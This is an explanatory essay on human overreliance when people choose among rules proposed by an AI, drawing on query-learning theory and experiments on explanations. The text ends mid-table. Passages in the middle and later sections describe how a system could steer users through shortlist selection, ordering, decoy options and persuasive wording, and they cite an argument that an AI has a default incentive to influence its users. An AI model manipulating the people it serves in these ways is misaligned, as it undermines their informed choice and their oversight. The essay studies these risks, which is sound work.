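# Persuasive presentation and overreliance when people choose among hypotheses proposed by an AI

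## Why an AI would ask a person to choose between rules

A person can teach a computer a rule by example. A manager marks some expense claims as suspicious, and a learning system looks for a general rule that reproduces her verdicts and can handle new claims. A small set of examples rarely singles out one rule, because several rules may fit every example and still classify the next claim differently. One remedy is for the system to show the manager those rules and ask which one she had in mind.

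Asking a person to choose between rules relies on their judgment of rules they did not write. They may pick a rule because it came first, was well written or came with a confident argument. If that rule is wrong, the system repeats the mistake in later cases. Few experiments have tested this choice directly. Most research on how people use AI advice is about verdicts on single cases, so its findings apply to a choice among general rules only by analogy.

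### Several rules for one set of examples

The usual illustration is a story in which researchers train a neural network, a program that adjusts itself until it matches the labels on its examples, to spot tanks hidden in a forest. It does well on their photographs, but somebody then notices that all the pictures with tanks were taken on sunny days and all the pictures without them on cloudy days, so the network has learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

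The story is a fable. The writer Gwern, who traced it in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, found contradictory versions going back to 1992. In some the clue is the weather, in one it is the angle of the shadows, and in another it is the way a laboratory developed two rolls of film. Gwern's best guess is that the story grew out of a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s, about a project whose data did not have the flaw. In a similar but better-documented case from 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues built a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, but they made it bad on purpose to see whether people would notice.

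The story illustrates a problem whether or not it is true. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page from a wiki on AI alignment, points out that a human who looked at the labelled photographs might see several concepts that someone could be trying to convey, such as tanks, sunny days, or bright pictures. The human might then ask "Which of these possible categories did you mean?", or produce new pictures that fit some of the concepts but not others. The page calls this situation inductive ambiguity and proposes that a learning system should notice the ambiguity and ask the user to resolve it, since the data needed to resolve it automatically do not exist.

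Suppose that every expense claim a manager has flagged was over $500, lacked a receipt and was filed at a weekend, and that every claim she let through had none of these features. The system proposes three candidate rules, which are general rules that fit her examples: R1 "over $500", R2 "no receipt" and R3 "filed at a weekend". The manager meant R2.

| Claim | R1 "over $500" | R2 "no receipt" | R3 "filed at a weekend" |
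|---|---|---|---|
| $900, no receipt, Saturday | flag | flag | flag |
| $900, receipt, Tuesday | flag | pass | pass |
| $40, no receipt, Tuesday | pass | flag | pass |
| $40, receipt, Saturday | pass | pass | flag |
| $40, receipt, Tuesday | pass | pass | pass |

The manager's examples are all like the first row or the last. Three yes-or-no features make eight kinds of claim, and the examples cover only two of them. Each of the other six could be flagged or passed, so 2⁶ = 64 different rules fit her examples. R1, R2 and R3 are three simple ones. If the system adopts R1 without asking, it gives the wrong verdict on four of the eight kinds. For example, it flags a $900 hotel bill with a valid receipt and passes a $40 taxi fare without one.

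*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes what happens when a language model settles such a question alone. The model reduces a term with several legitimate readings to one, and the user may never learn that there were others. The paper separates ambiguity, where a term has several distinct meanings (as in the choice between R1 and R2), from vagueness, where one meaning has unclear boundaries (as in whether a crumpled, half-legible slip still counts as a receipt). It focuses on contested words such as "qualified" or "hate speech", which have no single right reading. The manager, however, has a definite rule in mind, so the harms the paper lists apply to her only by analogy.

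A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that noticing the ambiguity is the hard part. The commenter argues that a moderately sophisticated system could predict that a human would object to one of two proposed classifications, so the problem seems to be more about getting the system to care about the answer than about its ability to learn. The reply there is that a system may have to learn by induction even what a "user" is and what a user wants, and it cannot use that knowledge before it has learned it. In the expense claims example, both sides can agree that a system cannot infer R2 from examples that R1 fits equally well, however well it reasons. It needs either outside knowledge of how managers think or an answer from this manager.

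Developers have begun to train AI systems to ask users questions. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes training scenarios that place the company's Claude models in ambiguous situations and reward them for pausing, on the grounds that some gaps are matters of intent "that only the user can settle". The training also has to keep the agent from stopping at every question, which would make it much less useful. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, classifies the reasons why Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stops work on its own. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between proposed approaches; another 13% of stops were to clarify vague requests. These figures cover one product and rely on Claude's own classification. A choice between approaches to a programming task also usually sets a plan for one job rather than a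 rule for many. Still, people who work with such agents now routinely choose from lists written by an AI.

### Asking about cases and asking about rules

The system can ask the manager two kinds of question. A case-level question asks for the right verdict on one case: "Would you flag this $900 claim, with a receipt, from Tuesday?" A hypothesis-level question asks about a whole rule: "Is 'no receipt' the rule you meant?"

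Dana Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) formally defines membership and equivalence queries. Let L\* be the set of cases that the target rule picks out, here all claims without a receipt. In a membership query, the learner presents one case x, and the teacher says whether x belongs to L\*. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a whole set L. The teacher answers yes if L = L\*, and otherwise says no and returns a counterexample, which is a case in one set but not the other. If the learner proposes R1, the manager could return the $40 taxi fare, which R1 passes but she would flag.

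In Angluin's poker example, the target is the set of pairs of hands in which the first beats the second. Suppose the learner proposes "the first hand contains two or three cards of equal value". The teacher might reply with a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, a counterexample because the first hand fits the description but loses. Another counterexample is a queen-high hand against a jack-high one, where the first hand wins without fitting the description.

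Asking about whole rules can settle many cases with one answer. Six kinds of expense claim are open. If the system considers all 64 rules possible, each question about a single kind of claim settles that kind and halves the number of rules left, so the system needs six answers. A truthful yes to R2 settles all six kinds at once. Asking about rules saves more questions as the number of features grows. Ten features make 1,024 kinds of claim, which is too many for a manager to go through one by one.

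Rule-level questions also catch mistakes that badly chosen cases miss. In an example from Arbital, a tank classifier has already settled on brightness and queries its user only to find the threshold. It shows meaningless fields of pixels at middling levels of light, the user answers "not tanks" to each, and it concludes that tanks require strong sunshine. Similarly, an expense system that had settled on R1 might ask about claims of $450, $300 and $100, all without receipts, get the answer "flag" each time, and lower its threshold without discovering that receipts mattered. The question "Did you mean the amount or the receipt?" would have exposed the error. So would a separating case, one on which two candidate rules give different verdicts, if the system had looked for one. Angluin adds that a more general question may be more reasonable in fields where the system cannot easily make up realistic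 cases, such as X-rays of possible tumours with just the features it needs to ask about.

The system learns far less from a bare no than from a yes. If the manager rejects R1 without saying why, 63 of the 64 rules remain. Angluin proved that even a teacher who supplies counterexamples can, if unhelpful, force the learner through 2ⁿ − 1 proposals, eliminating one rule at a time, when each possible rule picks out exactly one string of n binary digits. The number of proposals depends heavily on which counterexamples the teacher chooses. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* that in this kind of problem a wrong proposal and the truth disagree on just two strings. A teacher who picks one of the two at random reveals the answer half the time, so the expected number of rounds stays constant however many rules there are. The system therefore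 learns much more from a manager who says "no, because you would miss this taxi fare" than from one who says only "no".

### What the method assumes about the teacher

The teacher in these proofs is an oracle that knows every case the target covers and compares the whole proposed rule with the whole target without error. But Angluin wrote that it "may be unreasonable to expect correct answers to equivalence queries" from human experts. She suggested instead drawing cases at random, having the expert classify them, and treating the rule as confirmed if it agrees with every classification. She thought it was reasonable to ask experts to classify cases. In the closing remarks of *Queries and Concept Learning*, she expected errors in the answers to every type of question, and thought that some would reflect "consistent ignorance or bias of the informant". Consistent errors do the most damage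 here because the system cannot average them out by asking again.

Later theory relaxed only part of the assumption. *Malicious Omissions and Errors* lets the teacher answer "I don't know" to some questions about single cases, but still assumes that any counterexample to a whole rule is correct. Braverman and colleagues, who have in mind deployed AI systems that developers revise after user complaints, let the teacher accept a rule that is merely good enough, but require the teacher to accept any rule that matches the target exactly. The manager does not reliably meet either condition. She may accept R1 because every claim she can remember flagging was over $500, without judging it good enough for the claims she has not seen, and she may reject R2 because its wording strikes her as too crude.

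Angluin also assumes that the learner's description language contains at least one expression for the target. A manager whose real rule was "no receipt, unless the claim is for mileage" could not find it among R1, R2 and R3, however carefully she read them.

### What the system controls

The formal model does not cover how to present hypotheses to a person. Angluin represents each hypothesis by an index, a number that stands for a set of cases, and sets aside the question of how to describe hypotheses as "too important to be given any detailed treatment". A manager cannot answer "Is it rule 17?" without a description of the rule, which the system writes.

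The system draws up the shortlist, the set of candidate rules that the manager sees, and could leave R2 off it. It also controls the presentation, meaning everything about how a rule appears except which claims it flags. "Over $500" and "large claims, above $500, where most of the money goes" flag the same claims, but the second wording also gives a reason to choose the rule. The system can list R1 first, illustrate R1 with a lurid $4,000 dinner and R2 with a lost bus ticket, argue longer for one rule than the other, or say that it is 90% sure.

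Suppose 200 managers all mean R2. The system proposes R2 to 100 of them and R1 to the other 100, and 80 in the first group and 60 in the second adopt the rule they are offered. The acceptance rate, the share of proposals that people adopt, is 80% for correct proposals and 60% for incorrect ones. The 60 managers who adopted R1 show overreliance, which means adopting a wrong proposal, and the 20 who turned down R2 show underreliance, which means rejecting a correct one. Discrimination is how well people's acceptances separate correct proposals from incorrect ones, and its simplest measure is the gap between the two rates, here 20 percentage points. If friendlier wording raises both rates by 15 points, more managers adopt the right rule when the system proposes it and more adopt the wrong rule when it proposes that, but the gap stays at 20 points. A study that reported only the overall rise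 in acceptance would make the wording look like an improvement.

Steering is any change in which rule people choose that is caused by how the rules are presented or by which rules are on the shortlist. If managers who would have picked R2 pick R1 because it is at the top of the list, the order has steered them. Steering can also push people towards the right rule, and it can happen without the system aiming for it. However, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that an AI whose goals involve its users has an incentive by default to influence them.

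### Judging a description

A manager who accepts R2 has approved two words, but she hasn't settled how the system will interpret them or whether it will follow that interpretation. For example, she hasn't settled whether a card statement or a photograph of a receipt counts as a receipt. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses this gap for the written principles that developers use to train AI models. Different readers interpret and apply the same principle differently, so the outcomes can be inconsistent, and current systems often struggle to follow simple rules even after someone has fixed the interpretation.

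People also misjudge rules whose meaning is exact. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 adults a grid-based game of capture the flag and a specification, a set of formal constraints on how the blue team could move. Participants decided whether every plan that met the specification would win the game for blue. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could meet it, or that blue could meet it and still lose. Each participant judged 30 specifications, some as raw formulas, some as decision trees and some in English.

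Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", which made them mostly right about valid specifications and mostly wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suspect that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Participants were almost equally confident in their right and wrong answers. They tended to prefer the English version, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy.

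This is close to direct evidence, since people were judging whole rules. But they were judging whether a rule would work rather than recognising one they already had in mind, and most expense policies are far easier to read than temporal logic. The affirmation bias also appeared without anyone trying to persuade the participants of an answer.

Siu and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study, in which people trained in a related logic judged whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. This task is closer to a case-level question, and accuracy was higher. The comparison is loose, because the earlier participants had relevant training and only two answers to choose from. For future work, Siu and colleagues suggest two approaches that they did not test. One is to show people several specifications and ask which one is valid, to counter the tendency to answer yes. The other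 is to pair each specification with examples of the behaviour it produces.

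## Whether explanations help people tell right proposals from wrong ones

The system could try to help the manager by explaining why it proposes each rule. In research on AI advice, an explanation is anything the system adds to an answer to show the basis for it, such as highlighted words, a list of the features that counted most, a short if-then rule or a paragraph of argument. Designers hope that people will recognize a wrong answer when the reason given for it is poor. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance into two kinds. Some push people to weigh the evidence themselves, while others use explanations to teach people how the system works and how reliable it is.

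The main experiments on explanations again concern single cases, such as whether a student would pass a course or whether a used car was overpriced. Rules differ from cases in ways that could make explanations more or less useful.

### Acceptance and discrimination

In a hypothetical example, an expense system proposes rules one at a time, and managers accept or reject each one. Adding explanations raises the share of correct rules they accept from 80% to 90%, and the share of wrong rules they accept from 40% to 60%.

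| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong rules accepted | 40% | 60% |
| Right decisions, if 70% of proposals are correct | 74% | 75% |
| Wrong rules among those accepted, if 70% of proposals are correct | 18% | 22% |
| Right decisions, if 50% of proposals are correct | 70% | 65% |
| d-prime | 1.09 | 1.03 |

A manager makes a right decision when she accepts a correct rule or rejects a wrong one. Out of 100 proposals, 70 of them correct, managers without explanations accept 56 correct rules and reject 18 wrong ones, which makes 74 right decisions. With explanations, they accept 63 correct rules and reject 12 wrong ones, which makes 75. But a larger share of the accepted rules are now wrong, 18 of 81 compared with 12 of 68 without explanations. If only half of the proposals are correct, the same explanations reduce the share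 of right decisions from 70% to 65%.

Whether explanations improve overall accuracy depends on p, the share of proposed rules that are correct. Explanations raise acceptance of correct rules by 10 percentage points, which gains 0.10 × p, and acceptance of wrong rules by 20 points, which loses 0.20 × (1 − p). The gain and the loss cancel when p is two thirds. In general, if acceptance rises by c for correct rules and by w for wrong ones, accuracy improves only when p is above w / (c + w). Even if people respond to the explanations in the same way, a study will therefore find that explanations raise accuracy if its AI is right 75% of the time and lower it if its AI is right 60% of the time.

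This calculation weights both kinds of mistake equally. Adopting a wrong rule is usually worse than rejecting a correct one, because the manager gets wrong verdicts until somebody notices, whereas rejecting a correct rule means answering another question. If adopting a wrong rule is five times as bad, the break-even point in the example rises from 67% to 91%.

The gap between the two acceptance rates shrinks from 40 points to 30, which looks like a clear loss of discrimination. Some of that comes from the percentages themselves, since a rate that starts at 80% has little room to rise. Psychologists get round this with a measure called d-prime. It assumes that each rule strikes the manager as more or less convincing, that correct rules are more convincing on average, and that she accepts every rule above some bar. d-prime is the distance between the average correct rule and the average wrong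 rule, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(acceptance of correct rules) − z(acceptance of wrong rules)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Without explanations, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.09. With explanations, it is 1.28 − 0.25, or 1.03. The explanations have made managers only slightly worse at telling correct rules from wrong ones. They have mainly made managers more willing to accept any rule, correct or wrong. If managers without explanations became less choosy, until they accepted 60% of wrong rules, they would accept about 91% of correct ones.

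### When the AI is no better than the person

Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that in the studies where researchers had often reported that explanations made people more accurate, the AI alone did better than the person and the AI together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people correctly judged 51% of the reviews on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone correctly judged 87%. When the AI is more accurate than the person, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their scores, whether or not they understand the explanation.

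Bansal and colleagues therefore picked questions on which the AI was about as good as people. In two tasks, one with beer reviews and one with book reviews, participants judged whether each of 50 reviews was positive or negative. People in pilot studies got 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews right on their own, and the AI got 84% of each. In the third task, participants answered 20 logic questions from a book for the American law-school entrance test. People averaged 67% on these questions and the AI 65%. On the reviews, participants earned bonuses for beating the AI's score, so blindly following the AI earned no bonus.

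The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers and, after screening, kept around 100 per condition. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that counted most, either for the AI's answer only or for both possible answers. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument. One of the researchers condensed the book's reasoning for each correct option and wrote an argument for each wrong option in the same tone and at similar length. A third version gave one argument when the AI was confident and two when it wasn't.

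People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks. On beer reviews, they got 89% right, against 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. With highlights for the AI's answer, people got 88% of the beer reviews right. Highlights chosen by a human expert did not raise accuracy either, although more participants found them useful (53% against 38% on beer reviews).

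On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the overall scores didn't show. Explaining two answers weakened this effect but didn't significantly change overall accuracy. Bansal and colleagues reported no significance tests for the split between right and wrong advice, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result, but a pilot with 50 workers per condition had shown the same pattern on beer reviews.

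Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation of its answer were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the AI's mistakes on books easy to spot. Participants learned after every review whether they had been right, so a few obvious mistakes may have taught them to trust the AI less. One participant stopped following the AI's advice after two wrong answers. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the people on the book task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% on beer reviews and 11% on logic questions. If this is the reason, the highlights helped people who could already judge the review for themselves.

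### Explanations written by language models

Language models can now write a fluent argument for any answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether such arguments affect people's decisions. Their 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. A quarter saw only the prediction, while the others also read a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, which appeared word by word as in a chatbot. Each person made 20 decisions and found out after each one whether it was right.

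Marusich and colleagues preregistered the predictions that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with none. The increase with mildly persuasive explanations fell just short of significance, and the effect of extremely persuasive ones was, if anything, smaller. The extreme texts contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so participants may have found them hard to believe.

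The remaining results come from exploratory analyses meant to help explain the main results. Participants followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, and the difference was clearest when they saw no explanation. They agreed with the AI more when they saw explanations, but much of that extra agreement was with wrong predictions. About 30% of participants were more accurate than the AI when they saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% when the explanation was persuasive, though this difference could be due to chance. Extremely persuasive explanations made participants slower to decide.

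A small shift of this kind would probably not show up in measured accuracy. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, roughly as it was here, and explanations make people follow 5 percentage points more of both its right and its wrong predictions. Accuracy then rises by only 2 points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5), which an experiment with 80 people per explanation condition would easily miss. Explanations may therefore have changed people's decisions even though accuracy stayed flat.

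*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) did find that explanations improved accuracy. The study asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 judged each car from its photographs and specifications, and the researchers chose cars so that its advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Explanations raised people's accuracy from about 62% to 65%, in line with a preregistered prediction, but the gain was only just statistically significant on a one-sided test. Both figures are below the 75% that people would have scored by following the AI every time.

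Mishra and colleagues then split the result by whether the advice was right. With explanations, people accepted right advice more often (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%). They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, down from 40.0%, a difference well within chance. A direct test found no significant difference between the effect on right advice and the effect on wrong advice, so Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. A small improvement remains possible, and the figures correspond to a d-prime of 0.35 with explanations and 0.27 without. The experiment does show that, with explanations, people agreed more often with an AI that was usually right.

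In the same experiment, some participants saw the AI's overall verdict alongside separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone. This raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and cut overriding of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%, and here both changes were significant. By the formula above, the display breaks even when the AI is right about 55% of the time. With this AI, it raised participants' accuracy by about 2 points, which wasn't significant. With an AI that was right half the time, it would lower their accuracy if people responded in the same way.

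The effect appeared only when the two verdicts on a car agreed. In those cases, people who saw both verdicts overrode 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% for people who saw only the overall verdict. When the verdicts disagreed, showing both made no difference. The researchers had arranged for the AI to be right 75% of the time in both situations, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. Both verdicts also came from the same model, which could easily make the same mistake twice. People still seem to have taken agreement as confirmation.

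Explanations can also raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of answers right on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. After also seeing an explanation, they got 48.8% right but were more confident.

### Studies in which explanations changed little

In some experiments, explanations didn't even make people more likely to accept the AI's answer. The best-designed of these is reported in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, by Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020). The 300 participants predicted either people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. A third had no AI, a third saw the AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an explanation. Seeing the prediction made people more accurate about incomes but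 not about reoffending. Adding an explanation didn't significantly improve accuracy on either task, and it didn't make people follow the AI more often, whether the AI was right or wrong.

Among participants who saw explanations, 34 of 100 mentioned using the AI, compared with 21 of 100 who saw only predictions, but their decisions didn't reflect this difference. Alufaisan and colleagues planned the experiment to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a shift of a few percentage points like the ones in the used-car study.

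The explanations in this experiment look most like the manager's shortlist. Each was an if-then rule with a few conditions that were enough to determine the AI's prediction for a defendant, whatever the defendant's other features. But participants had to decide whether the defendant would reoffend, not whether the rule was a good one, and a rule that describes the AI's behaviour exactly can still give the wrong answer about the defendant.

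This result differs from that of Marusich and colleagues even though the two papers share three authors and both used the income task. Fluent paragraphs raised acceptance and terse rules didn't, so perhaps the prose persuaded people. That is hard to reconcile with the study by Bansal and colleagues, where highlighted words had the same effect as written arguments. The two income experiments also used different AIs and recruited people from different websites, so the form of the explanation may not be the reason for the difference.

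*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller study in a hospital, where 12 ward managers and 4 nurses saw an AI's suggestions for changing a shift plan. On average, they accepted 4.44 of six suggestions without explanations and 4.50 with them. Sixteen people are too few to rule out an effect, and a count of accepted suggestions doesn't show whether people accepted the right ones. The explanations were also very short, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

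Eye-tracking glasses showed that, with explanations, the typical participant spent 24% of their viewing time on the AI's suggestions, up from 19% without them, and 64% on the shift plan, down from 71%. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that explanations reduced the need to check the plan by eye. But explanations may equally have reduced the checking without reducing the need for it, since a ward manager has to look at the plan to know whether a shift is overstaffed.

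A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, as cited by Marusich and colleagues, is consistent with the null results. It found that adding an explanation to an AI's prediction often doesn't improve people's decisions. The analysis covered explanations based on features and rules, and it predates the fluent explanations that language models now write.

### When checking is cheaper than trusting

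One reply is that most of these explanations gave people nothing they could easily check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people choose how much effort to spend. They can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer using its explanation, or accept it unchecked. Accepting takes no effort but risks a mistake. On this account, people check only if checking takes less effort than doing the task themselves and the risk of a mistake is large enough to justify that effort.

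Suppose 30% of the expense system's rules are wrong, and the manager spends an hour clearing up after each wrong rule she accepts. She then loses an average of 18 minutes for each rule she accepts without checking. A check that always catches the mistake is worth making if it takes 5 minutes, but not if it takes half an hour. Nobody does this sum in practice, but Vasconcelos and colleagues think people unconsciously weigh effort against reward in a similar way.

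In five studies with 731 participants in all, people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. On easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. On harder mazes, which took real effort to solve alone, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. Explanations also worked better when they were easier to follow, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when accuracy earned them more money.

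This may explain many of the null results. Reading an argument about a logic question saves little or no effort compared with thinking about the question. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, only 2% of people on the logic task reported using explanations to check the AI, and the researchers suspected that checking was too much work.

It also suggests making acceptance take more effort. Buçinca and colleagues tried this in 2021 with measures such as delaying the explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people then accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Explanations had the opposite effect in the invented example, where people accepted more of both.

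Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that whether it faithfully describes the AI's reasoning is largely irrelevant. If an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can trace the path and see whether it crosses a wall. Computer scientists call evidence that is hard to find but quick to check a certificate. A list of the words that led an AI to classify a review as positive is not a certificate, because the AI may have relied on those words and still be wrong about the review.

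In support, Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from earlier papers. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, including trivia questions and the mazes, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation had the same effect. But Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, when the results were already public. The evidence would be more convincing if someone classified the explanations before running the experiments.

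### From single cases to rules

The view that explanations help by making proposals easier to check predicts that they will do little to help people judge whole rules. To check R1 in full, the manager would have to compare its result with her own judgment on every kind of claim, and asking about a whole rule was supposed to save her that work. Otherwise she has to accept or reject the rule on a general impression. An explanation such as "large claims are where most of the money goes" adds to that impression but doesn't shorten the check.

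It is far easier to show that a rule is wrong than to show that it is right, because one counterexample is enough. If the system shows the manager that R1 would pass a $40 taxi fare without a receipt, she can see in seconds that R1 isn't what she meant. No single case can show that R2 is right, because a rule that gets one claim right may get the next one wrong. Fok and Weld mention a similar asymmetry in mazes, where a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that there is no way out. So explanations that spell out what a rule would do to particular claims should help people reject wrong rules, as long as the rule gets some of those claims wrong. Explanations that argue for a rule should mainly make people more likely to accept it.

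Telling the manager that R1 "matches every claim you have marked" is truthful but doesn't help her choose among the candidates, because every candidate, including R2 and R3, must match those claims too. It may still sound to her like strong support for R1. In the used-car study, agreement between photographs and specifications similarly had no bearing on whether the advice was right, yet it made people more likely to accept the advice. Nobody seems to have tested whether people discount a good fit when every candidate has one.

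There is a serious argument that the pessimistic findings don't apply to choosing a rule. Fok and Weld limit their claim to decisions about individual cases. They accept that an explanation of how an AI reasons may well help people debug it or predict how it will behave on new cases. Choosing a rule is much closer to those tasks, because the manager wants to know how the system will treat all claims, not whether one claim is suspicious, and she can learn that from the rule.

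Bansal and colleagues mention a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. Experts who could read the whole model noticed it had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk, and they suspected a spurious correlation. An explanation of one patient's prediction might never have revealed this. But people in the capture-the-flag experiment by Siu and colleagues could also read whole rules, and they mostly declared them valid. The doctors had a reason to be suspicious of asthma in particular. The manager may have no such reason to suspect "over $500", because it is a sensible rule for expenses even though it isn't her rule.

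An AI that proposes rules may also be right less often than the AI in these experiments, whose accuracy was usually between 65% and 85%. If three rules disagree with one another about some claims, at most one can be what the manager meant. A system that has no grounds for preferring one and picks at random is therefore right at most a third of the time, below the break-even point of two thirds in the invented example. If a third of proposals were correct, the explanations in that example would reduce right decisions from 67% to 57%, and more than half of the accepted rules would be wrong. A system with good outside knowledge of what managers usually want would do better.

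A general tendency to say yes matters less when managers compare rules side by side and must pick one, because they can't accept them all. The model behind d-prime gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose the invented managers see one correct and one wrong rule and pick whichever seems more convincing. They pick the correct one about 78% of the time if neither rule has an explanation, 77% if both do, 86% if only the correct one does, and 66% if only the wrong one does. These numbers assume that an explanation makes a rule more convincing by the same amount in a comparison as in a yes-or-no decision, which nobody has checked. But they suggest that unequal explanations would do more damage on a shortlist than explanations as such, even if nobody intends to deceive.

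Bansal and colleagues, Marusich and colleagues, and Alufaisan and colleagues also told participants in their experiments after each decision whether they had been right, so anyone who trusted the AI too much had between 20 and 50 chances to notice. The manager chooses a rule only once and won't get this feedback. If she picks R1, she may hear nothing until an employee complains about a flagged hotel bill, and she may never hear about the taxi fares that R1 lets through.

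The manager has an advantage over all of these participants, who were guessing at facts about strangers, because she is the authority on what she meant. If she could have stated "no receipt" before seeing the shortlist, she will probably recognise it at once, and an eloquent case for R1 shouldn't sway her much. The book reviews, where people could easily see the AI's mistakes, are the closest parallel. But many people teach by example because they can't put their rule into words, and a manager in that position may work out what she meant while reading the system's proposals. An experiment could compare these situations by giving some participants a written rule to teach and letting others form one from examples. It could then offer both groups correct and wrong rules, with and without explanations, and measure how often people accept each.

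## Drawing up the shortlist of rules

The system selects and orders the rules before the manager reads any of them. Sixty-four rules fit the claims she has marked, and a screen has room for perhaps three or four. A poor shortlist can keep her from choosing the right rule even if every description on it is clear, neutral and accurate.

### How a list can settle the choice

Suppose the system shows the manager R1 "over $500", R3 "filed at a weekend" and their combination, "over $500 and filed at a weekend". All three match every claim she has marked, but she meant R2 "no receipt", which isn't on the list. Whichever rule she picks, the system will give the wrong verdict on four of the eight kinds of claim, which is no better than tossing a coin for each kind.

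A manager who already had "no receipt" in mind would notice that it was missing. One who was still working out what she meant might not, because nothing on the screen points to the gap. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) gives an example from a web search about how the chance of having twins changes with the mother's age. Google's automatic answers listed surprisingly high rates for women over 35. They left out the rate for younger women, which was even higher, and didn't mention that all the figures came from fertility treatment. A reader would probably assume that the missing rate was low and take the answer as confirmation that older mothers have more twins. Glassman and colleagues point out that people have to notice an AI's choice before they can undo it, whereas designers usually concentrate on letting people undo choices.

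A list that includes R2 can still favour R1. The system could add a clumsier version of R1, such as "over $500, filed at a weekend, by someone who travels often", which makes "over $500" look simple and sensible. R2 has no clumsier version on the list to make it look better. Marketing researchers call the added option a decoy, and it can work even if hardly anyone chooses it.

Listing several wordings of the same rule can raise or lower its chance of being chosen. If the list reads "over $500", "large claims", "high-value claims" and "no receipt", a manager who is unsure and picks at random will choose a rule about amounts three times out of four, instead of half the time with one wording of each rule. But if a company adopts the most popular rule among its managers, duplicates can split the vote. If 60 of 100 managers care about receipts and 40 about amounts, three wordings of the receipt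 rule might get 20 votes each, and "over $500" would win with 40.

Order matters if some people don't read the whole list. Suppose that 100 managers choose between R1 and R2, and that R2 is correct. If 30 of them take whichever rule is at the top and 80% of the other 70 choose R2, then 86 managers end up with the right rule when R2 is at the top and 56 do when R1 is. Preselecting a rule has the same effect on anyone who clicks "continue" without reading.

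Order effects are familiar from ballots, default effects from pension plans and decoy effects from shops, but they apply to the manager only by analogy. She may already know her rule, whereas a shopper comparing two cameras may have no settled preference that the list could override.

### People picking from hypotheses written by an AI

*Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that had people pick from machine-written rules. It used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The solver sees a few example pairs of grids and has to apply the rule to a new grid. For each of 100 puzzles, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, wrote 64 hypotheses in English about the rule. GPT-4 then turned hypotheses into programs, ran them on the example pairs and revised the ones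 that failed.

Testing one hypothesis cost up to $1.50, so testing all 64 could have cost $96 per puzzle. Wang and colleagues therefore tried two ways of shortening the list. In one, GPT-4 summarised the 64 hypotheses into eight. In the other, a human annotator read all 64 and selected a correct one, if there was one.

| Source of the hypotheses | Puzzles solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
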